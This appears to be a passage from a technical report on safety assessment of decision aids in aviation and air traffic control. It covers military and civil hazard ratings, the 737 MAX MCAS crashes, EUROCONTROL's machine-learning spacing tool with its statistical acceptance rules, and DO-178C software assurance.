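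None of this is binding yet. EASA published its first proposed AI regulations in November 2025. In September 2026, Ryan reported that the agency still had to respond to the comments on them and that a second proposal would apply the general framework to individual areas of aviation.

### The military scheme

*MIL-STD-882E*, the US Department of Defense's system safety standard, also covers conventional software. It assigns each function a software control category, which reflects how much autonomy and command authority the function has and how well other mechanisms protect against its faults. Assessors combine this category with the severity of the worst accident to get a criticality index from 1 to 5.

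The standard leaves out the software's probability of failure because nobody can estimate software reliability the way they estimate hardware reliability, according to a passage quoted by LDRA, a firm that sells software-testing tools.

| Control category | What the software does | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Autonomous | Controls hardware with no chance for anyone to step in safely | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
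| 2 Semi-autonomous | Controls hardware but leaves time for independent safeguards, or displays information on which the operator must act immediately | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 Redundant fault tolerant | Issues commands that someone else must complete, or informs critical decisions, with several independent safeguards | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 Influential | Informs the operator's decisions, but avoiding an accident does not depend on a response to it | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
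| 5 No safety impact | Has no control over anything hazardous and supplies no safety information | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The index sets the minimum work, which the standard calls the level of rigour. Index 4 requires safety-specific testing. Index 3 requires in-depth testing and an analysis of the requirements and the architecture. Index 2 adds an analysis of the detailed design, and index 1 adds an analysis of the code. If the developer does not complete the tasks for index 1, the programme must record the software's contribution to risk as high, and the programme manager has to decide whether to pay for the missing work.

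The heading tool shows how much the rating depends on timing. In one version, it suggests headings ten minutes before two aircraft would come too close. The controller is watching the same traffic on radar and has other ways to spot the conflict, so the tool is classed as influential (category 4). A collision would be catastrophic, and that severity combined with category 4 gives index 3.

Now suppose the centre uses the same calculation for a last-minute warning. With forty seconds left, a red heading appears and the procedure requires the controller to transmit it at once. If the software is late or wrong, nothing else is likely to prevent the collision. The software therefore belongs in category 2 and the index is 1, so the developer must also analyse the detailed design and the code. The tool "only advises" in both versions, and it may run the same program.

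A strict assessor might dispute the lower rating because category 4 covers "safety-related" information, a term the standard reserves for accidents of marginal or negligible severity. On that reading, the lowest possible rating for a tool that could contribute to a collision is category 3, with index 2, and even that requires independent safeguards. But the matrix also has a cell for influential software with a catastrophic outcome, so the programme should record which reading it adopted.

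Severity terms can't be safely carried over from one scheme to another because their definitions differ. A single death or a loss of $10 million is enough to make an accident catastrophic under *MIL-STD-882E*, whereas ICAO's example scale requires multiple deaths or the loss of the aircraft.

Revision E is still the edition to use. GlobalSpec's catalogue entry, *MIL-STD-882E Change 1* (2023), lists the amended text of 27 September 2023 as the most current, and revision F does not appear to have been issued. DeLuca and Vega's Pentagon presentation, *MIL-STD-882E* (2024), reported that a technical group had found 62 gaps in the standard. A working group still had to recommend a revision and a standardisation council had to approve it. The alternatives included cancelling the standard in favour of a non-government one.

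### Severity classes for aircraft systems

Civil aircraft designers start from the failure condition, which is the effect of one or more failures on the aircraft and the people in it. They sort these conditions into classes, and for large aeroplanes each class has a limit on its average probability per flight hour. The fourth column below shows what each limit would permit in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 20 years, or 60 million hours in total.

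| Class | Typical effect | Limit per flight hour | Events permitted in 60 million hours | Development assurance level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 10⁻⁹ | 0.06 | A |
| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin; a crew too burdened to be relied on; serious or fatal injury to a few people | 10⁻⁷ | 6 | B |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin or increase in workload; possible injuries | 10⁻⁵ | 600 | C |
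| Minor | Slight increase in workload or some inconvenience | 10⁻³, for reference | 60,000 | D |
| No safety effect | None | None | No limit | E |

The limit of 10⁻⁹ comes from a rough calculation in the official guidance. Historically, large aircraft had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and aircraft systems caused about a tenth of them, or one per ten million hours. The guidance assumes that an aircraft has about a hundred potentially catastrophic failure conditions and divides this allowance equally among them, which gives each a limit of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. Engineers calculate the rate from the failure rates of parts and how the parts combine, because it is too low to confirm by flying the aircraft.

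In addition, no single failure may cause a catastrophic condition, however improbable that failure is. A designer who relies on one sensor must therefore show that the worst effect of a false reading would not be catastrophic.

The calculation works for hardware because parts wear out or break at rates that engineers can measure. A software error, by contrast, causes a failure every time its triggering conditions occur. EASA explains that aviation safety assessments rely on disciplined development, rather than a numerical estimate of software reliability, to provide acceptable confidence that the risk of a serious error has been reduced. The development assurance level sets how rigorous that development must be, from A, the strictest, to E.

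A rating of "major" therefore allows the hardware and sensors behind the function to fail up to a hundred times as often as "hazardous" would, and the developer to write and check the software to level C, two steps below the strictest.

The design of the system can also lower the level. If a catastrophic outcome requires two independent functions to go wrong together, industry practice allows the designer either to develop both to level B, or to keep one at A and let the other drop as far as C. Issue 02 rules out such reductions for items inside machine-learning components. The June 2026 draft might allow a reduction on other grounds. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*, a governance board at EASA could lower the level by one for a system that demonstrably makes operations safer overall, though never for the most catastrophic failure conditions.

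### When the rating assumes a good crew

Assessors generally rate a failure by its effect after the crew has responded. This is reasonable in principle. If an engine fails in cruise, the pilots shut it down, descend and land, so it would be unrealistic to rate the failure as if they did nothing.

A fault can be rated too low when nobody checks that the crew will respond as assumed. If a fault will destroy the aircraft unless the crew corrects it, assessors who assume that the crew always will may rate the fault as major and allow it once in 100,000 flight hours. To keep the resulting accidents to one in a billion hours, crews would have to fail no more than once in 10,000 attempts. Most people would want evidence for that figure if they saw it written down, but it can go unexamined because a hazard table has no column for it.

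If the rating assumes that the crew will cope with the aid's errors, that assumption is less likely to be tested. A low rating requires less demanding evidence, and some of the evidence no longer required might have shown the crew failing to cope.

Wilkinson, Hall and colleagues (2020), in *Identify Safety Issues in Integration of Complex Digital Systems*, a study commissioned by the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), reviewed accidents in which an error in one component spread to others. Such errors often start in a sensor. In 2008, a faulty unit on a Qantas Airbus A330 near Learmonth, Australia, sent false spikes in the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air, and the flight-control system abruptly pitched the nose down. The crew regained control and made an emergency landing, after which 53 people went to hospital, 12 of them with serious injuries. Wilkinson,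 Hall and colleagues point out that in cases like this, the downstream equipment typically does what its requirements specify. Checking the software against those requirements would not expose the fault, because the requirements are incomplete.

A decision aid can meet its specification and still be dangerous if the specification assumes a crew response that nobody has tested, as happened with the Boeing 737 MAX.

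### The 737 MAX: the design and its rating

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted higher and farther forward. At a high angle of attack, the engine housings produced extra lift, which made the control column too easy to pull back. The rules require the pull to get heavier as an aircraft approaches a stall. Boeing corrected this with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which tilted the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. Pilots could counter it with a trim switch on the control column, or cut off power to the stabiliser motor.

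MCAS originally worked only at high speed. It activated only when both the angle of attack and the measured forces on the aircraft in a manoeuvre were high, and it could move the stabiliser by no more than 0.6 degrees. In 2016, after flight tests revealed handling problems at low speed too, Boeing extended MCAS to low speed, removed the force condition and raised the limit to about 2.5 degrees. MCAS could then move the stabiliser about four times as far while relying on only one kind of sensor, the angle-of-attack sensor.

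The MAX had an angle-of-attack vane on each side of the nose, but MCAS read only one of them on any flight. If that vane gave a false high reading, MCAS would push the nose down. When the pilot trimmed the nose back up, MCAS would stop, then start again five seconds later.

Boeing rated an unintended activation in normal flight as major. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) examined the basis for that rating in September 2019. Following FAA guidance, Boeing had assumed that pilots would readily recognise the problem, pull back on the column, trim away the force at once and follow a memorised procedure if the movement continued. Its test pilots had tried the failure in a simulator that reproduced only the stabiliser's movement. A false angle-of-attack reading can also set off the stick shaker, which rattles the control column to warn of a stall, and produce warnings that the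 airspeed and altitude readings disagree. Boeing had not tested how pilots would respond to the stabiliser's movement and these warnings together.

An investigation by the US House transportation committee, published in 2020, found that Boeing had assumed pilots would react in about four seconds. However, in a 2012 simulator session, one of Boeing's own test pilots had taken more than ten seconds and called the result catastrophic.

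If Boeing had rated the failure as hazardous, it would have had to show that false activation occurred less than once in ten million flight hours. That is hard with a single vane, which sticks out of the fuselage where birds and ground equipment can hit it. A catastrophic rating would have ruled out using a single vane.

The military scheme would not necessarily have caught the mistake. Its control category would have drawn attention to software that moved the stabiliser by itself. But a team that shared Boeing's confidence in the crew might have rated the accident as marginal. At that severity, even fully autonomous software gets index 3, which doesn't require analysis of the code.

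### The two crashes

On 28 October 2018, a Lion Air MAX flew from Denpasar to Jakarta with a newly fitted angle-of-attack vane that read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. A third pilot happened to be in the cockpit, and the crew switched off the stabiliser motor and completed the flight. The maintenance log entry did not mention the continuous stick shaker or the use of the cut-off switches.

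The next morning the same aircraft took off from Jakarta as Flight 610. The stick shaker started as the nose lifted. The captain trimmed against MCAS more than 20 times while the first officer searched for a checklist. He then handed control to the first officer, whose trim inputs were shorter, and the aircraft dived into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people aboard.

The FAA responded on 7 November with an order that told crews how to recognise the problem and to use the existing procedure for a runaway stabiliser. Its analysts estimated that, without a correction, the fleet might have about 15 more fatal crashes over its life. Boeing began work on new software. Until it was ready, the aircraft kept flying and the control was again the crew's response, although crews now knew what to expect.

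On 10 March 2019, the left vane on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 began to give wildly high readings shortly after take-off from Addis Ababa. After MCAS had pushed the nose down, the pilots cut power to the stabiliser motor, as the procedure required. But the engines were still at take-off thrust, and the aircraft was flying so fast that the force of the air on the tail kept them from turning the manual trim wheel. They restored the power, MCAS activated again, and the aircraft crashed six minutes into the flight, killing all 157 people aboard.

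A false vane reading is known to have triggered MCAS on three flights, and two of them crashed. Three flights are far too few to estimate how often crews would fail, but two crashes in three flights would be extremely unlikely if the true failure rate were anywhere near one in 10,000.

### What the investigators found

Indonesia's transport safety committee published its final report on the Lion Air crash in October 2019. The first of the nine contributing factors it listed was a set of assumptions about crew response that followed industry guidelines but were wrong. Because of these assumptions and Boeing's incomplete review of the cockpit effects, relying on a single sensor had seemed acceptable and had met the certification requirements. Factors outside Boeing included a repair shop's miscalibration of the vane, poor maintenance records, and the crew's poor management of the emergency.

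The manuals and training did not mention MCAS, so the pilots had no reason to suspect it. In a 2021 settlement with the US Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA's training-requirements group about the change to low-speed operation. A jury acquitted one of them of fraud in 2022, and prosecutors never charged the other.

The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, reviewed the certification and found that Boeing had not consistently updated the hazard assessment and other certification documents as MCAS changed. Information about the function reached separate groups in fragments, which made it difficult for any of them to see its full implications. In effect, the description of the aid's authority was out of date, and people kept relying on ratings from an earlier design.

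Investigators still disagree about the Ethiopian crash. In their final report, from December 2022, Ethiopian investigators blamed the repeated MCAS inputs caused by the false readings and traced those readings to an electrical defect dating from manufacture. The NTSB agreed about MCAS but concluded that an object, probably a bird, had struck the vane. It also argued that the report had neglected the crew's handling of thrust and trim, and the French investigators made a similar complaint. This disagreement has limited bearing on the hazard rating, which should have covered the possibility that qualified airline pilots would make mistakes under several simultaneous alarms.

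### The changes that followed

Authorities around the world grounded the MAX in March 2019, and the FAA lifted its order on 18 November 2020. The revised software compares both vanes and disables MCAS if their readings differ by more than 5.5 degrees. MCAS can act only once for each genuine high-angle event, and the software limits how far it can move the stabiliser so that the pilot can always hold the nose up with the column. The FAA also required pilots to train for the failure in a full flight simulator. Most of these changes reduce reliance on the crew.

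*MIL-STD-882E* ranks design changes and engineered safeguards above warnings, with procedures and training last. For accidents in its two most severe categories, programmes should avoid relying on procedures and training alone.

The NTSB made seven recommendations in 2019, including that manufacturers consider all the alerts a failure could produce and that the FAA develop better methods for testing assumptions about pilots. In December 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. For significant changes to an existing design, the Act calls for a safety assessment that considers the effect on the whole aircraft and uses realistic pilot response times. The manufacturer must update the assessment after later changes. Manufacturers must also tell the FAA about systems that can move the flight controls without a pilot's command.

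The FAA put parts of this into its regulations in 2024. In April it extended its SMS requirement to aircraft manufacturers, as the Act had ordered. In August it rewrote the safety assessment rule for large aeroplanes, bringing the severity classes closer to EASA's and tightening the requirements for hidden failures. The August rule is only partly a response to the crashes, because much of it came from advisory work that began long before them.

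Even if a law requires a realistic response time, someone still has to measure it. For the heading tool's last-minute warning, that means timing how ordinary controllers respond at peak traffic with the other alarms sounding, and counting how many transmit a wrong heading because the tool displayed it. Until the centre has those results, it should also rate the hazard as if the controller did nothing, and treat the difference between the two ratings as an unproven claim.

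## A worked assessment: a spacing aid for air traffic controllers

Controllers at a busy airport have to bring arriving aircraft close together without letting them get too close. EUROCONTROL has developed a decision aid that displays markers on the radar screen behind each arriving aircraft to show how near the next one may come. A use case in Issue 02 of EASA's concept paper describes the tool, from its purpose to a numerical rule for accepting its output.

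A marker's position depends on a prediction of how fast the next aircraft will fly. EUROCONTROL offers air traffic providers a service called COAST (Calibration of Optimised Approach Spacing Tool), which trains models to make these predictions from an airport's own traffic and weather records. COAST also includes a method for checking the models and deciding when to use them. *A Framework to Use Machine Learning and Provide Assurance*, by De Petris, De Visscher and colleagues, describes the method and its limits.

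### Why fixed distances waste time in a headwind

Every aircraft leaves a wake of spinning air behind its wings, and a strong wake can roll a smaller aircraft that follows too closely. Controllers have traditionally kept arrivals a fixed distance apart, set by the sizes of the two aircraft. Cappellazzo's *Runway Throughput Enhancement Solutions* shows one scheme in which an Airbus A320 must stay five nautical miles behind an Airbus A380.

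Suppose the A320 flies at 140 knots through the air. With no wind, it covers the five miles in 129 seconds. Against a 30-knot headwind, it moves over the ground at 110 knots and takes 164 seconds, so the runway stands idle for an extra 35 seconds. By Cappellazzo's figures, lengthening the average gap from 90 to 100 seconds reduces the number of possible landings from 40 to 36 an hour.

Time-based separation keeps the time between aircraft constant and lets the distance shrink. In the example, the A320 could follow 3.9 miles behind the A380 and still arrive 129 seconds after it.

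This alone does not make the shorter distance safe, because the wind also carries the wake back towards the A320. If both aircraft fly at the same airspeed, the A320 meets wake that is 129 seconds old at five miles but only about 101 seconds old at 3.9 miles, whatever the headwind. The shorter distance is therefore as safe as five miles only if wakes weaken faster in a strong wind.

NATS, the main air traffic provider in the United Kingdom, studied this at Heathrow. According to NATS's *The history of Time Based Separation (TBS)* (2025), the company began measuring wakes with a laser instrument in 2007 and collected data on more than 150,000 flights over five years. NATS's *World first 'Time Based Separation' goes live at Heathrow* reports that wakes dissipated more quickly in windy conditions. COAST's tests measure the time between aircraft rather than the strength of the wake, so the safety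 argument for the tool depends on findings like this.

### What the two markers show

The final marker shows the distance that must separate the two aircraft when the leading one reaches the runway threshold. EUROCONTROL calls this the final target distance.

Aircraft slow down before landing and the leader slows first, so a following aircraft placed on that marker ten miles out would end up too close. In Cappellazzo's example, an Airbus A340 has slowed from 160 to 135 knots while the A319 behind it is still flying at 160, so the gap closes by about 0.4 miles every minute. Controllers call this compression and have to estimate how much extra space to leave for it. The initial marker replaces that estimate by showing how far apart the aircraft should be before the leader slows down, so that they end up at the final target distance.

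EASA classes the final marker as level 1A (augmentation) because controllers already took the required separation from a table of distances. The initial marker is level 1B (assistance) because controllers have not normally defined this distance themselves and have to rely on the tool for it. They may still space aircraft closer together or farther apart than the initial marker suggests, as long as they respect the final one. The tool as a whole takes the higher level, 1B. It does not reach level 2 because the controller keeps full authority and the tool does not share or reallocate tasks.

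The case for putting the final marker at 1A is open to question. A controller can memorise a table of distances and notice when a displayed value is wrong, but not when the correct distance changes with the wind. EASA correctly attributes this difference to time-based separation rather than machine learning, but controllers at an airport that introduces both together will face both changes. The final marker also gets the lower level even though its errors could do more harm than the other marker's, since it shows the minimum separation.

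### Three hazards and nine criteria

EUROCONTROL's generic safety assessment identifies three hazards:

- **Wake encounter.** Some aircraft will meet a younger wake than they did under the distance rules, and it may be stronger.
- **Runway collision.** With arrivals closer together, the leading aircraft may still be on the runway when the next one needs clearance to land.
- **Mid-air collision.** The time-based distance could be shorter than the minimum that controllers must keep between any two aircraft on radar.

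The design contains a direct control for each. The tool calculates the wake distance from the required time, adds a buffer for uncertainty, allows for how long the leader will occupy the runway, and never puts the final marker closer than the radar minimum. It can also warn the controller when an aircraft is catching up with the one ahead.

The assessment then sets nine safety criteria, each of which limits the probability of an event per approach.

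| Criterion | Hazard | Event that must not become more likely |
|---|---|---|
| SAC#1 | Wake | A wake encounter of a given severity, for a pair spaced exactly at the time-based minimum |
| F1 | Wake | An aircraft far too close to the one ahead, whose wake is still active |
| F2 | Wake | A loss of wake spacing that nobody manages, with the tool in the right mode |
| F3 | Wake | The same, because someone chose the wrong mode or changed modes badly |
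| F4 | Wake | An imminent infringement of wake separation |
| F5 | Mid-air | A spacing conflict caused by a flight crew or an aircraft |
| F6 | Mid-air | An imminent collision |
| F7 | Mid-air | An imminent infringement of radar separation |
| R1 | Runway | A runway conflict caused by conflicting clearances from controllers |

Most of the criteria compare the new operation with the current one. SAC#1 instead compares a pair of aircraft in any headwind with the same pair under the distance rules in reasonable worst-case conditions, which for wakes means light wind. The distance rules gave more protection on windy days, because the distance stayed the same while wakes weakened faster. The tool can use up this extra protection and still satisfy SAC#1, so an aircraft could face a higher wake risk than it would have faced under the distance rules on the same windy day.

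The nine events are proxies, measurable stand-ins for the risk of an accident. EASA's *Acceptable Means of Compliance (AMC) and Guidance Material (GM) to Part-ATS* (2017) allows a provider to use a proxy only if it has a justifiable causal link to the harm, is sufficiently isolated from the other proxies, and is measurable with adequate certainty. Isolation may be hard to show here because, for instance, an imminent infringement of wake separation and an unmanaged loss of wake spacing could be two stages of the same event.

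Controllers recognise proxies and can therefore contribute to the assessment. EASA says the main disadvantage of proxies is that they do not provide a uniform measure of risk. A provider cannot add the nine results together or argue that fewer wake encounters make up for more runway conflicts, so the tool has to meet every criterion.

### No less safe than before

The criteria are comparative because of a European Union regulation, (EU) 2017/373, which has applied to air traffic providers since January 2020. It covers any change to a provider's functional system, meaning its people, procedures and equipment. The provider must choose safety criteria that, if met, predict that the system will be as safe after the change as it was before. The provider may instead argue that future improvements will offset a temporary reduction in safety, or that a permanent reduction has other beneficial consequences.

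In every case, the criteria taken together must also ensure that the change does not create an unacceptable risk to the service, and they must support safety improvements wherever reasonably practicable.

*L'application du règlement d'exécution (UE) 2017/373 IR ATM/ANS* (Plateaux, 2020), an interpretation from the French civil aviation authority's technical service, explains how this differs from the earlier rules. Those rules required providers to meet absolute targets for each class of severity, so an operation could become less safe as long as it still met them. When EASA proposed the new comparison, many providers objected that no existing method could measure a level of safety objectively, and the French provider called the idea academic. EASA kept the comparison but moved it and added the condition about unacceptable risk.

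A relative test is much easier to carry out for the spacing tool. Collisions on final approach are so rare that no airport could confirm from its own records that it meets an absolute limit, but gaps that are too short happen often enough to count before and after a change.

The relative test also has weaknesses. It accepts whatever risk the operation already carried. If a provider makes ten changes and judges each no worse within the accuracy of its measurements, ten small losses of safety could go unnoticed. Because all nine criteria are per approach, they also don't capture the added risk from handling more traffic. If landings rise from 36 to 40 an hour and the risk per approach stays the same, the expected number of accidents per hour rises by 11 per cent.

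The biggest difficulty is with new risks. A software fault could put every marker on the screen too close at once, and a printed table of distances has no equivalent failure. Plateaux concludes that a relative argument can be enough in simple cases, where the provider shows that the change brings no new risk and that the original operation was safe enough. In other cases the provider will probably need to add an absolute argument. A tool that calculates separation from predicted speeds and winds is hard to call simple, so a provider should expect to set an absolute limit on at least its failures.

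### The quantile rule

EUROCONTROL applies the relative test to wake separation numerically. Analysts use local records of low-wind conditions to calculate, for each aircraft type, how much time the old distance put between aircraft. These times vary because pilots fly at different speeds, so analysts describe them with the 1, 10 and 50 per cent quantiles, which are the times below which those percentages of aircraft pairs fell.

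Suppose that the times for one type were 116, 122 and 129 seconds. The tool may then place its markers closer together in a headwind, but the resulting times must satisfy all three limits:

- no more than 1 per cent of pairs below 116 seconds
- no more than 10 per cent below 122 seconds
- no more than 50 per cent below 129 seconds.

The rule applies to aircraft placed exactly on the final marker. De Petris and colleagues give two reasons for not designing to an error rate of zero. Controllers usually leave some margin beyond the marker, and a zero rate would require unrealistically large gaps.

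If the rule limited only the median, a tool could pass with a few very long gaps and a few dangerously short ones. If it limited only the shortest 1 per cent, the tool could move most of the traffic to just above that limit. With three limits, the lower half of the new spread has to resemble the old one. But the rule counts short gaps without measuring how short they are, so a pair one second under the 1 per cent mark counts the same as a pair forty seconds under it. Criterion F1, which covers aircraft that are far too close, therefore needs separate evidence.

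To place the final marker, the software works through these steps:

1. It checks whether the trained models are fit to use for this pair of aircraft in these conditions.
2. One set of models predicts how long the following aircraft will take to reach the runway from a series of distances.
3. From these times, the software finds the distance that matches each of the three reference times, and the distance that gives the leader time to leave the runway.
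4. A second set of models adds a buffer to each distance, to allow for variation in speed and errors in the predicted wind.
5. The software takes the largest of the three wake distances, but replaces it with the old fixed distance if that is shorter.
6. It places the marker at the largest of three values: the wake distance, the radar minimum and the runway distance.

For example, the three wake distances for the A320 might be 3.9, 4.0 and 4.2 miles. If the radar minimum is 2.5 miles and the runway distance is 3.1, the marker goes at 4.2 miles, the largest of these distances and less than the old five miles.

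Because of step 5, the tool never sets a longer wake spacing than the old rule did. If the models predict that five miles would give too little time, perhaps because of a tailwind, the tool still uses five miles as the wake distance. That is as safe as before, but the time between the aircraft may break the quantile rule. A regulator could reasonably ask why the tool does not display the longer distance, since the regulation requires support for safety improvements where practicable.

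### How many test pairs are enough

A test on recorded flights can only estimate the true share of short gaps, and a small sample can give a good result by luck. The calculation below is illustrative and is not part of EUROCONTROL's published rule. It assumes that the pairs are independent and uses the common 95 per cent confidence level.

If exactly 1 per cent of all pairs fall below the 1 per cent mark, a test of 10,000 pairs will contain about 100 of them. The chance of finding 83 or fewer is less than one in twenty, so a provider that does can claim, with 95 per cent confidence, that the true rate is under 1 per cent. A result of 95 does not support that claim, even though it is below 100.

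| Limit | Most pairs allowed below the mark in 10,000 | Most allowed in 300 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 83 | 0 |
| 10 per cent | 950 | 21 |
| 50 per cent | 4,917 | 135 |

The assessment needs at least 299 pairs, because with fewer, a run without any short gaps could too easily be luck. With 300 pairs, even one below the 1 per cent mark is too many.

This is a severe test for a rare aircraft type. Suppose only 0.5 per cent of its pairs fall below the mark, half the permitted rate. A sample of 300 would still contain at least one such pair about 78 per cent of the time, so this satisfactory type would usually fail. A larger sample would help but take a long time to collect. If the type makes up one landing in a thousand, even 300 examples require 300,000 landings, or 7,500 hours of operation at 40 landings an hour. Analysts also need separate examples of the type for training.

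The problem is worse with real pairs because they are not independent. Consecutive arrivals fly through the same wind, so one bad wind forecast can shorten a whole series of gaps. Most aircraft also belong to two pairs, as the follower in one and the leader in the next. Ten thousand pairs recorded over a few windy weeks therefore contain less information than ten thousand independent pairs would.

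EUROCONTROL's actual check on subgroups is somewhat more lenient. The measured error rate must be below the target plus a small tolerance, and the upper end of its confidence interval must be below the target plus a tolerance. The use case gives no figure for either tolerance. If the tolerance on the upper limit were one percentage point, for example, a subgroup of 300 could pass with one short gap, and the test would show only that the true rate was probably below 2 per cent. A provider should state and justify the tolerance in its safety case.

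Testing many subgroups also raises the chance that at least one above the limit will pass. If 40 aircraft types each had a true rate slightly above the limit, about two would pass the 95 per cent test by chance.

### Checking the models

The final test must be run on flights whose data were not used to build the models. Under the requirements, the tool must meet its design criteria on an independent set of local radar and weather records, both overall and in subgroups. The subgroups must cover at least the wake categories of both aircraft, the surface headwind and crosswind, and the most common types of following aircraft.

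Without the subgroups, the results for common aircraft could hide a serious fault in how the tool handles a rare type. One rare type might account for 50 of the 10,000 pairs in the illustrative test. All 50 could fall below the 1 per cent mark, and the tool would still pass overall if only 33 of the other pairs did.

De Petris and colleagues recommend dividing the data into four independent parts: one for the speed predictions, one for the buffers, one for deciding when to trust the models, and one for the final test. This tool's developers used three parts and trained the predictions and buffers on the same flights. A model usually predicts the flights it was trained on better than new ones, so its errors look smaller than they would on new flights, and the buffers may be too small. The data used to decide when to trust the models should reveal this problem, but the models will then qualify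 for fewer flights.

Developers also compare the trained models with a simpler physics-based model, which uses only the aircraft type and the wind to calculate the distance. The comparison can include combinations of aircraft, runway and wind that the airport has never recorded. The two results should broadly agree. The trained models should need smaller buffers for common cases, because they use more information, and the complete method should give larger buffers for rare cases.

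The comparison should reveal a gross error in the trained models. EASA requires the two sets of results to be statistically in line, but a bracketed note in the published requirement shows that the actual criterion still has to be defined. Agreement is also weak evidence that the results are correct where both models depend on the same wrong wind measurement.

Developers must also investigate the cases in which the two models differ most, until they understand them. For example, the trained model might put one airline's aircraft half a mile closer than the physics-based model does. The airline's pilots may actually slow down earlier, or the records may contain only a few of its flights, all made on the same calm day. The first explanation supports the shorter distance, and the second is a reason to reject it.

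De Petris and colleagues also describe stability checks. Developers retrain the models on slightly different data to see whether the predictions change much. They also test inputs with one value at the limit of its permitted range, then inputs with most or all values at their limits. Other test inputs contain values that never appeared in training.

### When the trained models do not apply

EASA's use case acknowledges that there is too little data to prove the models safe for every combination of inputs. The tool therefore uses them only where the test results support them. It checks that each pair of aircraft qualifies on airline, aircraft type, runway, and the combination of wake categories and wind.

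For a pair that does not qualify, the tool uses conservative models without machine learning. These are based on the average airspeed of the aircraft type in a similar headwind, with a large buffer. If the type is too rare to have a reliable average, they use the worst behaviour recorded in its wake category. The tool reverts to the fixed distance when no time-based minimum exists for the following aircraft, or when the calculated distance is longer than the fixed one.

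So a rare type gets a larger gap instead of having to pass a test that it cannot realistically pass. Since such aircraft are rare, the runway loses little capacity. De Petris and colleagues write that the conservative approach guarantees safety. That claim is too strong for the conservative models, because a new type could approach faster than any aircraft recorded in its category. The claim has better support for the fixed distance, because controllers already use that rule.

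Checking each feature separately is also a simplification, as De Petris and colleagues acknowledge. In their example, an airline flies a common type that the models predict well and a rare type that they predict badly. The errors on the rare type could disqualify the whole airline, which would be safe but waste capacity. Separate checks could also let an unsafe combination through. The airline might qualify because the models predict its common type well, and the rare type might qualify because they predict it well for other airlines, even though this airline flies it unusually fast. Checking each combination of airline and type would find the problem, but it would split the data into even smaller groups.

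### What each airport must still assess

EUROCONTROL's assessment is generic. Before using the tool, each provider has to carry out a full local safety assessment and get approval for its changed system. The company that builds EUROCONTROL's software into the provider's equipment has separate responsibilities, and that equipment needs a certificate, a declaration or a statement of compliance.

Much of the evidence applies only to the airport where it was collected. The reference times come from local low-wind records, and the runway distance depends on how quickly aircraft leave each runway. Local experts help define the conditions in which the models may operate. The provider must also set the acceptable error rates and agree them with its regulator.

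The use case proposes software assurance level 3 for the tool, on a scale for ground systems where level 1 is the strictest. The regulator, the provider and the company integrating the software have to confirm that level after the local assessment. An airport with no independent warning of lost separation, for example, may need a stricter level.

De Petris and colleagues state that COAST covers training the models, validating them and deciding when to use them, but not the software that runs them in the control room or the monitoring of live results. A provider could have excellent test results and still install the wrong version of a model, or connect it to a wind sensor that reports in different units.

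### Results in service

On 24 March 2015, Heathrow became the first airport to use time-based separation. NATS and the technology company Leidos built its tool, now called Intelligent Approach. The tool went into service six years before EUROCONTROL published COAST, so its early results are evidence for time-based separation but not for COAST's trained models.

NATS's *Enhanced time based separation scheduled for arrival early 2018* reports that delays caused by headwinds fell by 62 per cent. Heathrow landed an average of 0.8 more aircraft an hour in all winds, and 2.6 more when the headwind exceeded 20 knots. NATS later reported 2.9 more for strong-wind days in the first year. In March 2018 the company added better wake categories and an aid for compression. ADS Group's *Enhanced TBS adds resilience to Heathrow operations* reports a further gain of about 1.4 landings an hour over the next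 four months.

By 2025 Amsterdam and Gatwick had joined Heathrow in using the concept, according to Cappellazzo. ICAO added time-based separations to its air traffic procedures in November 2024. De Petris and colleagues estimated that COAST could increase landings by up to 5 per cent in light wind, and by more in strong wind. They tested their framework with data from three major European airports.

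The safety results from Heathrow are encouraging but harder to interpret. In the first year, NATS counted 30 per cent fewer go-arounds (abandoned landings) caused by spacing and 30 per cent fewer reported wake encounters below 6,000 feet. These figures come from NATS, which helps to sell the product, and they compare one year with another, when the weather and traffic may have differed. The wake figure also includes only encounters that pilots noticed and reported. The percentage means little without the number of reports, because a fall from 30 to 21 could easily be chance, while a fall from 300 to 210 almost certainly could not.

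## Evidence for software and trained models

A tool like the spacing aid combines code written by programmers, which compares distances and draws the markers, with trained models that predict how fast an aircraft will fly. Aviation has used much the same method for decades to gather evidence about code written by programmers. Regulators and manufacturers are still developing an equivalent method for trained models.

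### What DO-178C asks for

DO-178C is the standard for software in civil aircraft. RTCA, a US standards body, published it in 2011, and its European counterpart EUROCAE issued the same text as ED-12C. DO-278A is a similar standard for ground-based air traffic systems. DO-178C sets objectives and leaves the choice of programming language and tools to the developer. The number of objectives depends on the development assurance level, which comes from the hazard rating.

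| Level | Objectives | Of these, objectives that need an independent check | What the tests must exercise in the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 71 | 30 | Every condition, shown to change a decision by itself |
| B | 69 | 18 | Every decision, with each possible outcome |
| C | 62 | 5 | Every statement |
| D | 26 | 2 | No requirement |
| E | 0 | 0 | No requirement |

The heading tool can serve as an example, because the ground standard follows the same pattern. Suppose the tool must blank its recommendation when an aircraft's position is too old. The work runs roughly as follows:

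1. **Requirements.** The team writes a high-level requirement: blank the heading when the position is more than six seconds old. It then writes low-level requirements detailed enough to code from, such as how to subtract the position's time stamp from the clock.
2. **Tracing.** The team records which low-level requirements implement each high-level one, and which lines of code implement each low-level one. Reviewers can follow the links in both directions, so they can find a requirement without code or code without a requirement.
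3. **Reviews.** Reviewers check the requirements, design and code against each other and against the team's written standards.
4. **Requirements-based tests.** Testers work from the requirements. They try a position three seconds old, one exactly six seconds old and one slightly older. They also try abnormal inputs, such as a missing time stamp or one later than the current time.
5. **Structural coverage.** A tool records which parts of the code the tests exercised. If some code never ran, the team has to find out whether a test is missing, a requirement is missing, or the code should not be there.

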